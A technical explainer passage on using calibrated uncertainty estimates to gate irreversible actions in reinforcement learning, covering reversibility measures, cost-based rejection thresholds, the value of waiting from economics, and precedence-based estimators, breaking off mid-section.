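# Calibrated uncertainty for gating irreversible actions in reinforcement learning

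## What a gate on irreversible actions is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. A gate on irreversible actions is a rule that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. It relies on a learned model that predicts whether the agent could return to its previous state after the action, or whether the action will cause lasting harm.

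Learning by trial and error requires repeated trials, but a physical robot often can't continue them on its own. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) attributed slow progress in robot learning mostly to the time robots spend collecting no data while they wait for a person to intervene. The problem still appears in *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms that learn with few resets. Objects drifted apart during training until they were out of the arm's reach, and the policy then earned zero reward until someone intervened.

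### The puck and the table edge

A robot arm might have to push a puck to a mark on a table with no rim. This example resembles the simulated pusher of Eysenbach and colleagues, which could knock its puck outside the workspace and then stayed stuck, while time kept passing, until the agent requested a reset. The rimless table comes from *When to Ask for Help* (2022), which narrowed a simulated table and removed its raised border so that a peg could fall where the robot couldn't retrieve it.

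The *state* is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of the arm and the puck. An *action* is the next small movement of the arm. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, often with some randomness in it. After each action the agent receives a reward, say 1 if the puck sits on the mark and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

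G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines two standard quantities in terms of the return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and follows the policy after that. Gates tend to use Q-functions because a gate has to evaluate a particular push before the arm moves.

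A Q-function can use a reward other than the task's. Suppose the agent earns 1 when the puck is back where it started and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1. Then Q(s, a) is the probability of getting the puck back after push a. Eysenbach and colleagues explain their gate this way, and this probability is nearly a definition of reversibility.

### How reversible an action is

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the *degree of reversibility* of an action as the highest probability, over all policies, of getting back to the state in which the agent took it. With a limit of K steps, and then with no limit:

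φ_K(s, a) = sup over π of P(back in s within K steps | took a in s, then followed π)

φ(s, a) = sup over π of P(back in s at any later time | took a in s, then followed π)

An action is reversible if φ is 1 and irreversible if φ is 0. These are the only possible values in a deterministic world, but on a real table φ can fall between them. For example, if a hard push sends the puck over the edge three times in ten, and a skilled arm can always restore the scene the other seven times, the push has a degree of reversibility of 0.7.

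The limit K makes the quantity observable, since no one can watch an agent forever. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), the agent notes each state and action, waits up to K steps, records a 1 if it returned to the state and a 0 if it didn't, and keeps a running average. But if K is too small, reversible actions count as irreversible. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) shows a position from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, where undoing a push against a wall takes 17 more actions. With K set to 10, that push counts as irreversible. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a discount instead of a cutoff, so a return after N steps counts for γ to the power N, which shrinks gradually as N grows.

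"Over all policies" is also hard to honour in practice. The agent has only its own policy, and the probability of return under that policy can never exceed φ. A clumsy arm early in training will fail to retrieve pucks that a better one would fetch easily, so its experience makes the world look less reversible than it is. (Grinsztajn and colleagues get at φ indirectly, with a precedence estimator, a classifier that guesses which of two observations came first.)

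Whether an action is reversible also depends on what counts as the same state. Krakovna and colleagues describe a gridworld in which the agent can push a box to the right and later push it back, but ends up on the other side of the box. Strictly speaking, the push is irreversible, but the difference is unimportant, so designers loosen the definition. Eysenbach and colleagues, for example, counted the scene as reset whenever a measure of closeness to the starting position, scaled from 0 to 1, passed 0.7.

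### Irreversible is not the same as harmful

Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to show that an irreversible action is not always a loss. A robot crossing a room may break a vase in its way, which is a loss, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Ferret estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels also require at least one irreversible move. If the task were to drop the puck into a bin, the irreversible push would be the goal.

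Reversibility also doesn't measure how much damage an action does. Once the agent can't return to the old state, φ is 0, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limitation. It treats every manual reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

Conversely, an action that someone can compensate for later may still do serious harm in the meantime, as *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a scheme for classifying the actions of AI agents, points out. Undoing an action also has a cost, which *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) illustrates with a shopping agent. Every step costs 1 except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Taking an item back out of the cart therefore costs 1, while getting back to a full cart after placing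 an order costs at least 3 if the order hasn't shipped and at least 12 if it has. A purely qualitative test would call the order reversible because the agent will eventually get back to a full cart, but no finite budget is sure to cover the attempts, since the item may sell out each time the agent tries to put it back.

A gate that checks only reversibility will block some harmless irreversible actions, such as making an omelette, and allow some costly reversible ones, such as placing an expensive order. A *safety critic* instead predicts harm directly, by estimating the discounted probability of a future safety violation after an action.

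### The parts of a gate

A gate needs a proposed action, an estimator, some account of the estimator's uncertainty, a threshold, and a fallback for when it stops the action. *Leave no Trace* has all of these in a simple form. A forward policy proposes a push. A second policy, which the agent trains to put the puck back, has its own Q-function, and this is the estimator. The push goes ahead only if

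Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

where Q_min is the threshold. Otherwise the arm doesn't make the push, and the reset policy takes over. For uncertainty, Eysenbach and colleagues trained 20 copies of the Q-function from different random starting points and, in most of their experiments, compared the lowest of the 20 values with the threshold. One pessimistic copy was therefore enough to stop a push.

The fallback varies more than any other part of a gate. Grinsztajn and colleagues have the policy sample again until it proposes an action that is reversible enough. The agent in *When to Ask for Help* can request a reset, and Canonaco and colleagues would ask a person to approve any action without an acceptable bound on its recovery cost. The choice matters because stopping usually interferes with the task. A gate that stops every push never loses a puck, but it also never lets one reach the mark, so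 a safety figure means little without the *execution rate*, the share of proposed actions the gate lets through.

A gate also differs from a penalty, which reduces the reward for irreversible actions but still lets the agent take one if the reward is large enough. A penalty suits tasks where some irreversible actions are worth taking, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. A gate blocks any irreversible action below the threshold, however much reward the agent would gain from it.

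### Calibration and discrimination

An estimator can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, among pushes with a predicted risk of 0.2, the puck should go over the edge one time in five. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks harmful actions above harmless ones, regardless of its scale. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) formalizes both. A predictor X of an outcome Y is calibrated if E[Y | X] = X, and it has no discrimination if X always equals the overall average E[Y].

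*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) uses two extreme models to show that either property can exist without the other. The table applies both models to ten pushes, two of which lose the puck.

| | Score for the 2 pushes that lose the puck | Score for the 8 that don't | Chance that a losing push ranks above a harmless one | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
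| Score A | 0.51 | 0.49 | 100% | Bad: the puck falls every time at 0.51 and never at 0.49 |
| Score B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% (every pair is a tie) | Perfect: 2 in 10 fall at 0.20 |

Suppose the designer decides that a risk above 0.3 is too high. With score A, the gate stops all ten pushes. With score B, it lets all ten through and loses two pucks. Raising the threshold to 0.5 makes the gate with score A stop exactly the pushes that would lose a puck. Score A is also easy to correct, since a map fitted on held-out data can send 0.51 to 1 and 0.49 to 0. Neither a different threshold nor such a map can help score B, because it contains no information about which pushes will lose a puck.

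Score B can look good if only its calibration is checked. Ferret puts the share of irreversible actions in Sokoban at about 1 percent, so an estimator that gives 0.01 for every action there would be well calibrated but useless for telling which actions are irreversible. Scores like A are common in practice. In the pusher experiments, the reset reward depended on the puck's distance from its starting place. Q was the discounted sum of that reward and ran from 0 to 100, with a usual threshold of 10. Q can rank pushes well, but a Q of 10 isn't a 10 percent chance of anything.

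### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even a perfect model of the table couldn't predict exactly where every puck will stop, because dust and small vibrations can make identical pushes end in different places. This spread due to chance is *aleatoric* uncertainty, and more data doesn't remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the spread due to the model's lack of knowledge. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) defines it in the usual way, as the part that sufficient data would reduce. If someone swaps in a heavier puck that the robot has never touched, the robot's uncertainty about that puck is epistemic.

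*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data of the same sort may never be sufficient to reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young's construction also applies to the table. Suppose the robot has only pushed the puck around the middle and doesn't know whether the edge has a slight lip that would catch it. One push at the edge would settle the question, but a million more in the middle would not help. Young's bounds imply that if one push in a thousand happens near the edge, the agent needs on the order of a thousand pushes before its uncertainty changes much. A gate that stops every push near the edge reduces that fraction to zero, so the agent's uncertainty about the lip may never shrink.

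So epistemic uncertainty is best understood as the part that the right data would reduce. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further, arguing that researchers have given "aleatoric" and "epistemic" too many meanings and should derive their measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) keeps both words, provided that researchers state which resource, such as more data or new features, is supposed to reduce the uncertainty. The milder position seems enough for a gate, since one can usually name the missing data.

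### Why the variance of a yes/no outcome adds nothing

Many estimators for gates predict a yes/no outcome: the puck is lost or it isn't. It is natural to want two numbers from such a model, the risk and the uncertainty about it, and natural to reach for the variance as the second. This doesn't work. Write 1 for a lost puck and 0 for a kept one, and let p be the probability of loss. The predictive variance is then

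Var(Y) = p(1 − p)

and p fixes it completely. A risk of 0.1 has variance 0.09, and so does a risk of 0.9. A risk of 0.99 has variance 0.0099, so a gate that stopped only high-variance pushes would let a nearly certain loss go ahead. For risks below one half, a variance limit is simply a second threshold on p under another name: stopping at variances above 0.09 means stopping at risks above 0.1.

The signal that does add something is the spread of the model's belief *about* p. Treat the unknown probability as a random quantity Θ with mean p. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, split the variance with the law of total variance:

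Var(Y) = E[Θ(1 − Θ)] + Var(Θ)

The first term is the aleatoric part and Var(Θ) is the epistemic part. Expanding the right-hand side gives E[Θ] − E[Θ²] + E[Θ²] − p², which simplifies to p − p², or p(1 − p). The total is the same as before, so only the split between the two parts adds information.

Two pushes can have the same predicted risk of 0.1 but different kinds of uncertainty. The robot has made the first push thousands of times, and the puck fell in one case out of ten. Θ is therefore 0.1 for certain, the aleatoric part of the variance is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0. The second push is on an unfamiliar table. The model gives a 90 percent chance that the edge has a lip, in which case the puck never falls, and a 10 percent chance that it has none, in which case the puck always falls. The aleatoric part is then 0 and the epistemic part is 0.09. The total variance is the same for both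 pushes, but looking at the edge would remove the uncertainty only for the second.

A model that outputs a single probability can't distinguish these pushes. The running average in *Learning to Undo* has this limitation because its table stores one number per state and action, without a count of the visits behind it. Estimating Var(Θ) requires a distribution over p or a substitute, such as the disagreement among several models. Variance is still an imperfect measure of ignorance, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes. A belief spread evenly from 0 to 1, which many people would call knowing nothing, has a variance of about 0.083, while a belief split equally between "never falls" and "always falls" has a variance of 0.25.

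When the target is continuous, such as the puck's stopping distance from the edge in centimetres, the predicted mean no longer fixes the variance. Seitzer and colleagues describe the common design, a network with separate outputs for the mean and the variance of a normal distribution. It learns both by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the log of the probability (here the probability density) that the model gave to what happened. Two pushes may both have a predicted stopping point 10 centimetres from the edge, one with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres and the other of 8. The chance of going over is less than one in a million for the first and about 11 percent for the second, but a gate that used only the mean would treat them the same. The predicted variance is meant to capture the aleatoric part, so a small value on an unfamiliar table is no evidence that the model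 has learned how the puck moves on that table.

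## When uncertainty should stop an irreversible action

A designer can calculate a gate's threshold before training any model, using the value of a good outcome, the value of a bad one, and the loss from stopping. The method comes from pattern recognition, where Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a system should refuse to classify an input. The rule weighs errors against refusals, because refusing more often reduces errors.

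### Setting the threshold from costs

In the simplest version, a wrong label has a loss of 1, a correct label has a loss of 0, and a refusal has a loss of c. The system should then refuse whenever its probability of error is greater than c. With two classes and c = 0.2, it labels an input positive if the probability of "positive" is above 0.8, labels it negative if that probability is below 0.2, and refuses in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule only requires knowing where the probability lies relative to the two thresholds. For example, the system answers "positive" whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Likewise, an estimator used to gate actions can be imprecise about high risks as long as it is accurate near the threshold.

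Chow treated all errors as equally costly, which doesn't suit a gate. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to unequal costs. Suppose that a push earns 1 if all goes well and loses 50 if the puck goes over the edge. Deferring costs 0.2, say for an operator's time, and the agent gives up the push. If p is the probability of losing the puck, the expected values are

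act: (1 − p) × 1 − p × 50 = 1 − 51p

defer: −0.2

Acting is better when 1 − 51p > −0.2, which means p < 1.2/51, or about 2.4 percent. For a gain G, a loss L and a deferral cost c, the rule is

p < (G + c) / (G + L)

So the gate should stop a push that has a 97 percent chance of going well. It should also allow some pushes that lose value on average. At p = 0.022, a push is worth about −0.12, which is still better than the −0.2 from stopping it.

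The threshold changes a lot with the penalties. If the penalty for losing a puck is 500, the threshold falls to 0.24 percent. If the penalty for deferring is 5, because the operator is asleep, it rises to about 12 percent. One fixed threshold is hard to justify when the penalty for interrupting someone changes during the day. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for such changes by writing the penalty for refusing as c(x), a function of the case at hand.

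### Why doubt about the risk is not enough

The agent rarely knows p. It seems obvious that the gate should be stricter when p is uncertain, but for a single action this is wrong, at least if the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. Write Θ for the unknown probability, as before. The expected value of acting is

E[1 − 51Θ] = 1 − 51 E[Θ]

and the spread of Θ has dropped out. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, drew the same conclusion in an analysis of nuclear plant failures: anyone who must decide without further information should use the mean of the distribution over the probability.

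When the action is repeated, an agent that knows less about the risk can, surprisingly, be more likely to avoid an accident. Suppose one agent makes 50 pushes knowing that p is 0.02. Its chance of losing no puck is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. A second agent thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.04. Its chance is half of 1 plus half of 0.96⁵⁰, or about 57 percent.

Each agent should expect to lose one puck, but the second agent's losses are more clustered. If it loses any pucks, it loses 2.3 on average, compared with 1.6 for the first. Howard shows more generally that the chance of r accidents in n such trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution over p, not only on its mean. This result does not imply that a wide spread is bad in itself, so anyone arguing for extra caution has to show that the spread changes what the agent gets from acting or from stopping.

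### Waiting in order to learn

The best-known argument of this kind comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects with uncertain environmental costs. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that even risk-neutral planners make irreversible decisions too often if they replace uncertain quantities with their averages, because the averages leave out the chance to decide later with better information.

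A small example shows how much this can matter. An action wins 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 12, for good. Acting now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

which is positive, so a plain expected-value rule would go ahead. But suppose the agent can pay 1 to learn the outcome first. It then acts only in the good case, and the plan is worth

0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the comparison as a rule. An agent should commit only if the loss from delay exceeds the expected loss from a mistaken commitment, which is the probability of a mistake times its size. Here the loss from delay is 1 and the expected loss from a mistake is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so the agent should wait. It should keep waiting unless the loss from delay reaches 4.8.

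The mistake is so large because the bad outcome is irreversible. If the agent could undo it and end up only 2 worse off, acting now would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile. McDonald and Siegel (1982) note in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that an investor who can always recover the full cost gains nothing by waiting. They found that when the cost can't be recovered, it can be right to wait until the benefits are twice the cost, even for fairly ordinary parameter values.

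The check also has to be accurate enough. Suppose it reduces the agent's reward by 1 and gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether the outcome would be good or bad. Acting only on a favourable result is then worth 2.84, compared with 1.2 for acting without the check. If the check is right only 60 percent of the time, using it is worth 0.68, so the agent does better to act without it. The break-even accuracy is about 65 percent.

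*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a business version. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10 percent interest rate, building now is worth $300, so the firm should build if the choice is now or never. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The firm waits because it would regret having built the factory if the price fell to $50. Risk aversion plays no part, since the firm would still wait if it could remove the price risk by selling widgets in advance.

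Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes Arrow and Fisher's *quasi-option value*, which is what learning adds once the agent has decided to wait, from Dixit and Pindyck's option value, which is the net gain from waiting over the agent's best choice if it could not wait. In the example above, the quasi-option value is 4.8 and the net gain is 3.8. If the delay cost 6 instead of 1, the quasi-option value would still be 4.8, but the agent should act at once. A positive quasi-option value therefore justifies waiting only if it exceeds the cost of waiting.

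#### What learning does to the threshold

Chow's c stands for everything that happens after a refusal. In the puck example it was a flat 0.2, on the assumption that the agent gives up the push. Suppose instead that for 0.2 the arm can move its camera, see whether the table edge has a lip, and then push if it does. As before, the lip alone decides whether the puck falls. Looking first is worth (1 − p) − 0.2, so acting blind is better only if

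1 − 51p > 0.8 − p

or p < 0.4 percent. The threshold is one sixth of what it was, although neither the gain nor the loss has changed.

The difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters here. Suppose a push has a predicted risk of 1 percent on both a familiar table and an unfamiliar one. Pushing at once is worth 0.49 on either table. Looking at the edge first lowers that to 0.29 on the familiar table, where the risk is pure chance (aleatoric), but raises it to 0.79 on the unfamiliar one, where the only doubt is about the lip (epistemic). A gate that uses only the predicted risk treats both pushes the same way, so it will get one of them wrong.

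Uncertainty is no reason to delay an action if no one can reduce it in time. Bernanke makes this point about investment, and the OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* makes the same point about ignorance of environmental damage. A large epistemic variance therefore only suggests that waiting might help. The gate's designer still has to name the observation that would reduce the variance, and check that the fallback makes that observation rather than just repeating the request ten seconds later.

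Bernanke also models thin evidence, using an urn of white and black marbles to represent the investor's belief. The share of black marbles is the estimated risk, and each new observation adds a marble. If 1 marble out of 10 is black, one more accident adds a black marble and raises the estimate from 10 percent to 18, but if 100 out of 1,000 are black, the estimate barely moves. Although the estimated risk starts out the same, news is much more likely to change the investor's decision when the urn is small. Bernanke proves that in this model the investor commits less when the urn is smaller.

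However, the case for waiting depends only on how likely the agent is to learn that the action would be a mistake, and on how bad that mistake would be. If the win of 10 in the example became an even chance of 5 or 15, the total variance would rise but the case for waiting would not change, because the agent would want to act in both good cases. A gate that stops actions whose predicted return has high variance would wrongly stop this one more often.

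### Losses that grow faster than their number

Spread also matters when a second accident does more damage than the first. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes pollution that is barely noticeable at low levels and near-catastrophic past some threshold. The average damage is then very different from the damage at the average pollution level, so a planner can't calculate expected damage from expected pollution alone.

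The two agents with 50 pushes show how the shape of the loss affects whether spread matters. If the workshop has spare pucks, we can compare three ways of counting the damage.

| What the designer minimises | p is 0.02 for certain | p is 0 or 0.04, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one puck | 64% | 43% |
| Expected number of lost pucks | 1 | 1 |
| Expected square of that number | 1.98 | 2.96 |

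Uncertainty about p is an advantage if the first accident does all the possible damage, and it makes no difference if every lost puck adds the same amount. If damage grows with the square of the number of pucks lost, because spares run out and production stops, the uncertain case is about 50 percent worse. The same holds when one gate controls many robots, because an error about p affects all of them at once. Howard's nuclear example has this structure, since the failure of one plant raises the probability that one must assign to the failure of the next.

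This argument does not apply to a single yes/no loss, since there is only one amount to lose. It applies to repeated actions and to outcomes that vary in size. In either case, it is better to include the true loss in the calculation than to add a general penalty on variance, which would also penalize uncertainty in the top row, where it does no harm.

### Estimates that are worst where data are thin

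So far E[Θ] has been the mean of a sensible belief about the risk, but a trained estimator's output may not be. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class instead of a common one, and tests this on remote-sensing images.

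Underestimates of risk are the dangerous errors for a gate, and they are common with small samples. Suppose pushes near the edge lose the puck 4 percent of the time, well above the 2.4 percent threshold. After ten such pushes, an agent has about a two in three chance of having lost no pucks. In that case, an estimator that reports the observed frequency gives an estimate of zero, and the gate allows every further push. After a thousand pushes, the observed frequency would fall below the threshold less than 1 percent of the time.

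Bernanke's urn avoids this error. If it starts with one white and one black marble, ten clean pushes bring the estimated risk down to 1 in 12, or about 8 percent, and the gate stays shut. It would take 41 clean pushes in a row to get below 2.4 percent. The decision rule still uses nothing but the mean. The caution comes from a mean that takes proper account of how little the agent has seen, and it depends on the starting marbles, which someone has to choose. (With 1 black marble and 99 white ones at the start, the gate would be open from the first push.)

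Most estimators are neural networks, whose mean estimates can be unreliable, so designers add a safety margin. Eysenbach and colleagues do this by gating on the lowest of 20 Q-values, which is far below the average when the values differ widely, as they tend to on unfamiliar states. Such a margin is sensible but easy to overdo, because if the estimate already includes the agent's uncertainty, the margin counts that uncertainty twice. Designers can avoid relying on the estimator's scale by choosing the threshold from held-out data, with a statistical guarantee on the result.

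### When waiting is the mistake

None of these arguments supports stopping every irreversible action. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher to the effect that irreversibility lowers an action's benefits, which one then weighs against its costs in the usual way. Sometimes the reduced benefits still exceed the costs.

Waiting can lose too much value to be worthwhile. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so starting now is worth 1. Waiting to learn the outcome before deciding is worth 1.5, but the agent gets that value a period later. If the delay destroys more than a third of the 1.5, the agent should start now. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that some opportunities disappear while people deliberate.

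Doing nothing can be irreversible as well. Pindyck's 2006 paper makes this point about environmental policy, where money spent on cutting pollution is gone for good, but so are the ecosystems that pollution destroys. The first fact favours waiting and the second favours acting early, and only the numbers can settle which is stronger. For the robot, imagine that the puck is already sliding slowly toward the edge, and has a probability q of falling if the arm holds still. Deferring now costs 0.2 + 50q, and the rule becomes

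p < (1.2 + 50q) / 51

When q is 5 percent, the threshold rises from 2.4 percent to about 7.3 percent. A gate that assumes stopping is always safe will block the rescue.

A gate that always blocks does badly even when stopping is safe. If a thousand pushes each have a 0.1 percent risk of losing the puck, allowing them all loses one puck and earns a total reward of 949 on average, while blocking them all loses no pucks but gives a total reward of −200.

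Li (2026) goes further in *Metis AI*, arguing that optimization is "the wrong paradigm entirely" where errors are unbounded and unrecoverable, and cites Arrow and Fisher, and Dixit and Pindyck, in support. Their models are poor support for that claim, because the value of waiting in them comes from optimizing over the later decision as well as the present one. Li is right that a one-shot calculation commits too early, but planning over more than one step fixes this. Fisher and Hanemann note that an analysis that allows for future information needs no separate correction for option value.

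The hardest objection to waiting, for a learning agent, is that it may have to act to get the information it needs. The argument for waiting assumes that information arrives while the agent holds back. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and they think it fits most conservation problems, since botanists can study a forest's plants without anyone felling the trees. In *dependent* learning, only the action itself provides information. In their example, a company learns how much oil is off the California coast by drilling exploratory wells. Dependent learning strengthens the case for at least some development.

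A reinforcement learning agent is often in the second position. For example, the agent that thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.04 can push until its first accident, which proves that p is 0.04, and then defer every remaining push, losing 0.2 each time. Over 50 pushes, this plan has an expected value of about 10.9, compared with −1 for the agent that knows p is 0.02 and pushes every time. Not knowing p is an advantage here only because the agent acts and can survive the accident that reveals p. How much it must risk to learn p depends on the task, as it did for the oil company. A few trial pushes with a worthless puck may reveal as much about the edge as pushes with one worth 50.

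## Choosing what the estimator predicts

A cost-based threshold applies to p, the probability of losing the puck. No one can observe p for a single push, so the estimator has to learn from events the agent can record. Designers have mostly used four kinds of event, and the resulting scores mean different things.

| Target | What it measures | Where the labels come from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
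| Temporal order | How often the old state follows the new one, in runs that contain both | Time stamps | Returns the agent never tried; the size of the harm |
| Return within K steps | The chance that the agent comes back in time | Waiting up to K steps after each action | Slow returns, and returns the agent never tried |
| Success of a reset policy | The chance that one trained policy restores the scene | Reset attempts | Returns beyond that policy's skill |
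| Discounted violation | The chance of harm, with distant harm counting for less | A signal that marks harmful states | Lasting changes that no one listed as harm |

### Learning from the order of events

The precedence estimator treats a fixed order of events as a sign of irreversibility. Ferret explains it with two examples. A glass that falls off a table is always whole first and broken later, whereas a dropped rubber ball bounces back up, so over many bounces "high" precedes "low" about as often as the reverse.

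Grinsztajn and colleagues train it without human labels. They draw two observations from one recorded run, at most w steps apart, and shuffle them. A network turns each observation into a vector, joins the two vectors and outputs a probability ψ that the pair is in its original order. With y = 1 if the shuffle kept the order and y = 0 if it swapped the pair, the network minimises the log loss

−[y log ψ + (1 − y) log(1 − ψ)]

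The window w excludes pairs that lie far apart in time, which tend to be either trivial or impossible to order.

Write ψ(x, x′) for the probability that x′ comes after x, given that a run contains both. A gate has to score an action before the agent takes it, so Grinsztajn and colleagues define the *empirical reversibility* of action a in state s as

φ̄_π(s, a) = E[ψ(s′, s)]

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and π is the policy that produced the runs. The score is the chance that the old state, s, comes after s′. A second network learns to predict this score from s and a alone, and the gate rejects any action whose predicted score is below a threshold β.

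Dropping the glass scores 0 and dropping the ball scores about 0.5. An action that the agent repeatedly undoes scores about 0.5 rather than 1, so the score is not a probability of return.

### What a low score proves

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the score is at least half the true probability of return under the same policy:

φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ φ_π(s, a) / 2

A score of 0.05 therefore means that this policy gets back at most 10 percent of the time.

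A high score proves much less. Suppose every run starts with the puck at B. From B, the arm gets the puck to A with probability 0.1, and from A, it pushes the puck back to B with probability 0.5. Otherwise the run ends. The push from A to B is hard to undo, since the puck returns to A with probability only 0.1. But any run that contains A also has a B before it, so counting the ordered pairs gives the push a score of 0.67. A gate would therefore rate it safer than a push that the arm can always undo.

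More often, the estimator makes the opposite error and scores a reversible action as irreversible. For example, an arm might push the puck from left to right in every run, while an operator carries it back between runs. "Left" then always precedes "right", so the push scores 0, even though a single push in the other direction would undo it. This score fits the data, and more runs of the same policy will only increase the network's confidence. A gate that uses this estimator would block the push that the task requires.

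A low score is evidence about the world, and not just about the agent's habits, only if the policy sometimes tries the way back. Grinsztajn and colleagues make this precise. If the policy takes every action in every state with probability greater than ρ, then

φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ (ρᴷ / 2) φ_K(s, a)

where φ_K is the highest probability of return within K steps under any policy. They consider the condition mild, since an agent that occasionally acts at random satisfies it. The guarantee weakens very quickly with K, though. An agent that picks one of four actions at random 10 percent of the time has a ρ of 0.025. An action that it could surely undo in one step must then score at least 0.0125, but for two steps the floor is 0.0003. For the Sokoban push that takes 17 moves to undo, even a policy that always chooses uniformly among four moves has a floor of about 3 in 100 billion. The real score may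 be much higher, but no trained network is accurate enough to use a floor like that.

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, had already run into this dependence on the policy. Their method learns a number for each state that tends to rise as time passes, so states with more broken vases should get higher values. Their counterexample is a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In data from such an expert, broken vases come first and whole ones later, and the learned arrow of time points backwards. They settled on data from a random policy, which is too clumsy to repair anything, and accepted that it explores complex environments poorly. (Their measure does have one advantage over the degree of reversibility: breaking a hundred vases counts about a hundred times as much as breaking one.)

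Grinsztajn and colleagues criticise training the estimator on data from a random policy. They prefer to train it alongside the agent, whose policy keeps changing and is encouraged to stay somewhat random. However, they used a random policy to train the estimator both in their tests of the gate on Turf and Cartpole+ and in Sokoban.

### Turf, Cartpole+ and Sokoban

*Turf* is a 10-by-10 grid with a goal, a stone path and grass that permanently turns brown when the agent steps on it. The reward does not depend on the grass. Grinsztajn and colleagues added the gate, with a threshold of 0.2, to an agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Over ten runs, the agent learned to reach the goal without ever spoiling grass during training, though it learned more slowly than PPO alone. With thresholds below 0.2 it spoiled some grass, and with thresholds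 above 0.4 it never reached the goal, because the gate could reject every route. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest starting at 0.5 and lowering the threshold until the agent can do the task.

*Cartpole+* extends a classic exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart, from 200 steps to 50,000. A random policy with a gate at 0.4 lasted all 50,000 steps. Without a gate, DQN, which learns Q-values with a neural network, scored at most 1,152, and M-DQN, a later variant, scored at most 2,801. The estimator was trained only on random runs, 100,000 of them, which averaged 20 steps each and totaled about 2 million steps. DQN and M-DQN also trained for 2 million steps.

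This result is striking, but Cartpole suits the method unusually well. Dropping the pole is both the irreversible event and the main way to fail, so a gate that blocks irreversible moves nearly solves the task. Turf is the better test because the shortest route to the reward crosses the grass.

A threshold that works in one setting may also fail in a more random one. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested a gated random policy on a grid beside a cliff, for up to 250 steps. Without wind, a threshold of 0.1 was enough for the agent to survive all 250. When wind pushed the agent toward the cliff with probability 0.1 at each step, the agent survived only 56 steps on average with the same threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.4 increased the average to about 249.

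The Sokoban experiment used the estimator to penalize actions rather than to gate them. IMPALA, a reinforcement learning agent that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once, lost reward whenever the estimator was more than 90 percent confident about the order of two successive states. With the penalty, it learned faster than plain IMPALA and consistently solved all 1,000 levels in the set. This shows that the score is useful even where few actions are irreversible. It doesn't show that a gate would work in Sokoban, since a strict gate would forbid the irreversible pushes that many levels require.

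The window in that experiment was 15 steps, so no training pair could span the 17-move return. The network could only have recognised that push as reversible by generalising from other positions. Grinsztajn and colleagues saw the same performance with windows of up to 120 steps, so the short window apparently did little harm.

### Counting returns

*Learning to Undo* drops the classifier and keeps a table of running averages instead. With y as the latest result, 1 for a return within K steps and 0 for none, the update is

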